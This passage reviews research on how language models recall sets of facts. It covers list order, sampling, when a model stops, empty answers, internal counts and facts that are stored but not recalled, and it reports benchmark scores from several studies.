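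By 2023, GPT-4 could write out whole lists. In *Limits of Zero-shot Probing on Object Prediction*, Ghosh measured its average F1 at 63% across 21 relations in that year's LM-KBC challenge. The score was 94% for a country's official languages but 33% for its states or provinces and 31% for a person's employers. Some of the errors came from the reference data. For one person, GPT-4 gave "actor", "producer" and "director", while the reference list also included "film actor", "television actor" and "voice actor".

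### Lists that models know in order

If asked to list the 16 states of Germany, Gemma-3 12B will most likely give all of them in alphabetical order. When Schrader and colleagues gave the model nine random states and had it continue the list, it tended to leave out Bremen.

They collected 37 sets that people usually list in a particular order, such as US presidents by date and planets by distance from the sun. They then placed different items at the start of the model's answer. These are the F1 scores for Gemma-3 12B:

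| Start of the list | Under 15 members | 15 to 50 members | Over 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% |
| The usual first item | 92.2% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| One random item | 90.1% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| Several items, shuffled | 84.7% | 73.9% | 48.2% |

The clearest comparison is between the two conditions that start with a single item. In sets with over 50 members, starting from a random item instead of the usual first one lowered performance by about ten points. The larger drop in the last row is harder to interpret because there was no test with several items in the usual order, so supplying more items could lower performance even without the shuffling.

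A fixed order makes a list easier to continue and to end. In an alphabetical list of German states, "Lower Saxony" follows "Hesse", so the model can choose the next state from the last one alone, without comparing every candidate with everything it has written. It can also stop when it reaches "Thuringia", the last state in the alphabet. If the list starts in shuffled order, the model has to suppress earlier answers to avoid repeating them, and nothing in the list itself marks the end.

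A complete list of German states is weak evidence that the model has stored a set of objects for Germany, because the model may instead have stored a series of one-to-one links in which each state leads to the next. Schrader and colleagues likewise suggest that training can lead models to store such relations as sequences instead of separate facts.

### Candidates that never reach the list

Schrader and colleagues also used early decoding on Gemma-3 12B, which has 48 layers. They gave the model "Mercury" as the first planet and tracked the other seven. From around layer 20, all seven moved towards the top of the ranking, and later layers sorted them.

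The sorting was measured in 12 of the sets by correlating the ranking of the remaining items with their usual order. Up to about layer 25 or 30, the starting item made almost no difference. After that, the correlation rose to about 0.5 when the list started with the usual first item, and was lower for later starting items. Starting with the last item made the ranking follow the usual order less closely but didn't reverse it.

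This result extends the evidence from Yan and Jia, who measured only the answers that the model was about to write in a list of three. Here, seven valid objects rank highly at a single answer step. But like Yan and Jia's measurement, this one leaves out wrong candidates, such as Pluto or the Moon.

The list of 34 Formula 1 world champions is the most informative case. Starting from the first champion, Giuseppe Farina, the model named most of the drivers in order but left some out. Three of the missing drivers had ranked highly, especially early in the list, but never ranked first at any answer step. The model can therefore omit an object that was among its leading candidates. Starting from Max Verstappen, the most recent champion, the model followed no clear order and named fewer drivers. This evidence is limited to two runs on one topic, and some drivers' names may share a first token.

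### Does popularity decide what comes first?

When a set has no usual order, a model probably lists the most common members first, because training pushes each answer's probability towards its share of the text. The evidence fits this but is indirect. Singhania and colleagues found that BERT gave high probabilities only to common professions when predicting people's occupations. Ghosh found that GPT-4 tended to name a person's recent employers and leave out earlier ones, which suggests that recency matters too.

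For familiar sequences, models seem to follow the usual order rather than list the most frequently mentioned items first. Earth and Mars presumably appear in far more texts than Mercury, yet Mercury comes first in lists of planets. None of these studies compared an object's position in the list with how often it appears in the training data. That comparison would require a model with public training text, such as OLMo, and sets without a standard order, such as the cities of France.

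### One list or many samples

A researcher can ask a model for one answer many times and collect the results, instead of asking for a list. Because the samples are independent, earlier answers don't influence later ones, and the model can't end the list early. But nothing suppresses repeats, so common answers take up most of the samples.

Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared these approaches using school mathematics problems, which have one right answer but several ways to reach it. Qwen3-8B produced solutions in three ways:

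| Method | Usable solutions | Distinct phrases | Distinct calculation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.23 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Several solutions in one response | 2.81 | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| One at a time, with earlier solutions shown | 4.87 | 63.4% | 79.8% |

The second row has an unfair advantage because it has fewer solutions, which leaves less room for repetition. The third row still shows much more variety than independent sampling without that advantage. Seeing earlier answers therefore helps a model avoid repeating itself, at least with solutions to mathematics problems. The experiment doesn't show which method would find more French cities.

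For sets of facts, the number of samples needed depends on the members the model produces least often. Suppose a system takes 256 samples and keeps every name that appears at least twice. A name that appears in 1% of samples has a 73% chance of being kept. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 3%. The rule removes many one-off errors, but it also removes valid answers that the model rarely produces.

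Khalil and Mourad's system, which came third in the 2026 challenge, used a rule of this kind (*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, 2026). It sampled 64 to 256 times, kept the answers that recurred and returned an empty list if none did. For relations with hundreds of possible answers, it also checked low-frequency answers.

Another option is to split the question. Bui and colleagues asked for an award's winners in six passes. One was general, four covered different periods, and one covered less prominent or non-Western winners. When they used a single pass instead, F1 on awards fell from 25% to zero on the validation data. The comparison covers only ten awards, and a score of zero suggests badly formatted output was part of the problem, since even a poor list should contain a few right names.

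In the 2025 challenge, splitting the question seems to have helped precision more than recall. The winning system, which Albert-Roulhac (2026) describes in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, combined 20 sampled answers to each question and found 19% of award winners with a precision of 5%. A rival system that split the question found 21% with a precision of 16%.

### Deciding that the list is finished

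Yan and Jia's prompts asked for three answers, which set the length of the list. A prompt such as "List the cities of France" sets no length, so ending the list competes with the remaining cities for probability at every answer step. Their experiments don't show which parts of a model raise or lower the probability of stopping.

Even a small tendency to stop early matters in a long list. If a model should list 25 cities and has a 3% chance of stopping after each of the first 24, it reaches the 25th only 48% of the time. After Nagasawa and colleagues trained BART on lists, most of its wrong answers still had too few items when the correct list had four.

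The best place to stop also depends on the score. Under F1, adding another name raises the expected score if

chance that the name is right > right answers / (answers given + valid answers)

The right-hand side is half of the current F1. For the list with an F1 of 62%, adding any city with more than a 31% chance of being right should raise the score. A system tuned for F1 should therefore keep adding answers well after they have become unreliable, and its lists will be longer than those of a system that gives only high-confidence answers.

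A model could stop at the right point if it knew the size of the set. Ghosh found that GPT-4 was wrong almost half the time about how many children a person has and how many episodes a television series has. Half of the errors about children were off by one. A model that relied on these numbers would therefore stop at the wrong point for many sets, even if it counted its own answers perfectly.

### When the right list is empty

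A model must sometimes stop without giving any answer, for example when asked where a living person died. In the 2025 challenge, 100 test questions asked for a person's city of death. The scorer appears to give a blank answer full precision, and to give every answer full recall when there is no city to find. If so, the published averages are enough to work out what the systems did, since each person has at most one city of death.

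| | Organisers' baseline | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| 57 people with no city to give: left blank | 0 | 49 |
| 43 people with a city to give: right city | 8 | 7 |
| 43 people with a city to give: left blank | 0 | 29 |

The F1 score rose from 8% to 56% entirely because the winning system left answers blank; it named one fewer city correctly. Bui and colleagues likewise found that removing their check for empty sets cut F1 from 50% to 36% for cities of death and from 76% to 57% for stock exchanges.

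An empty answer can mean that no valid answer exists or that the model can't supply one. Ghosh reports that GPT models sometimes return "none" and sometimes "unknown", but the challenge treats both as empty. Distinguishing them would show whether a model had stored the fact that there is no answer.

### A count that doesn't reach the output

A model might also track its progress through a list but fail to use that information. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a similar failure in a simpler task. When given the word "apple" ten times in a row, Llama-3.2-1B reported eight, even though a linear probe could read the right number from the hidden state after every layer.

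In this model and two other small ones, Venkatesh traced the error to MLP layers 85–93% of the way through the network. These layers overwrote the right number with a fixed wrong one. Switching off the layer mainly responsible changed the wrong answer.

The probe may have been detecting the length of the text rather than a count, because each extra word made the prompt one token longer. The task also repeats one word and requires no recall. The closest test to a list of cities used ten different words separated by commas. The two Llama models answered 14 and 11, while all three Qwen models answered correctly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the correct count internally. It is still unknown whether models track their progress through a list of facts in this way.

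### Missing or out of reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates facts a model hasn't stored from stored facts it can't recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and cut off the source passage for each just before the object. A model counted as having stored a fact if it supplied the object from this context in more than half its attempts. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass four questions without the passage, two from subject to object and two in reverse.

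GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that were not directly recalled. Part of the gap arises because the test for knowledge was stricter than the test for storage. A fact counted as stored after one success, but a single failure, even on a reverse question, meant it did not count as known.

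Every question in the benchmark has one right answer, and the researchers discarded facts whose questions had several. The results therefore don't measure how much of a set a model has stored. For the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The same may hold within a set, in which case many of the small towns missing from a model's list of French cities are stored in its weights.

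Work on sets gives some direct evidence that models can fail to retrieve answers they have stored. Bui and colleagues raised one model's F1 on land borders from 27% to 98% by having it reason step by step and check each side of a country in turn. The weights were the same, so the model must have stored most of those neighbours already. Some of the gain came from better formatting, because the plain prompt required the model to recall the countries and write valid code at the same time.

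Wording can have a similar effect. GPT-4's F1 score for listing the elements in a chemical compound rose from 45% to 95% when Ghosh replaced "has parts" with "has elements". The model may simply have misinterpreted "has parts".

Differences between models remain even with better prompts. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B scored 42% and 43% on the challenge's validation data with plain prompts, but 51% and 65% with the full system, so their similar scores with plain prompts do not show that they knew about the same amount. Bui and colleagues report that the larger model did better on obscure places and awards, but that very rare ones remained a problem. Some of those facts are probably missing from the weights.

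An incomplete list doesn't predict failure on other questions about the same set. In KnowledgeBerg, the correlation between the F1 of a model's list and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that set was 0.002. One possible reason is that models can use members they fail to list. But the questions also require several steps of reasoning, and a model can guess among the options, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence that models know members they don't list.

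A test for sets could apply the method of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to each object that a model leaves out. If Toulouse is missing from the list, the researcher could write a passage that starts from France and narrows the choice to one city, for example by mentioning Airbus's headquarters. Some passages should describe cities in other countries, to check that the model isn't just naming any city that fits. Suppose a model lists 15 of 25 cities and names six of the other ten when given such passages. It has then stored at least 21 of them, and the other four may be missing or may need a different cue.
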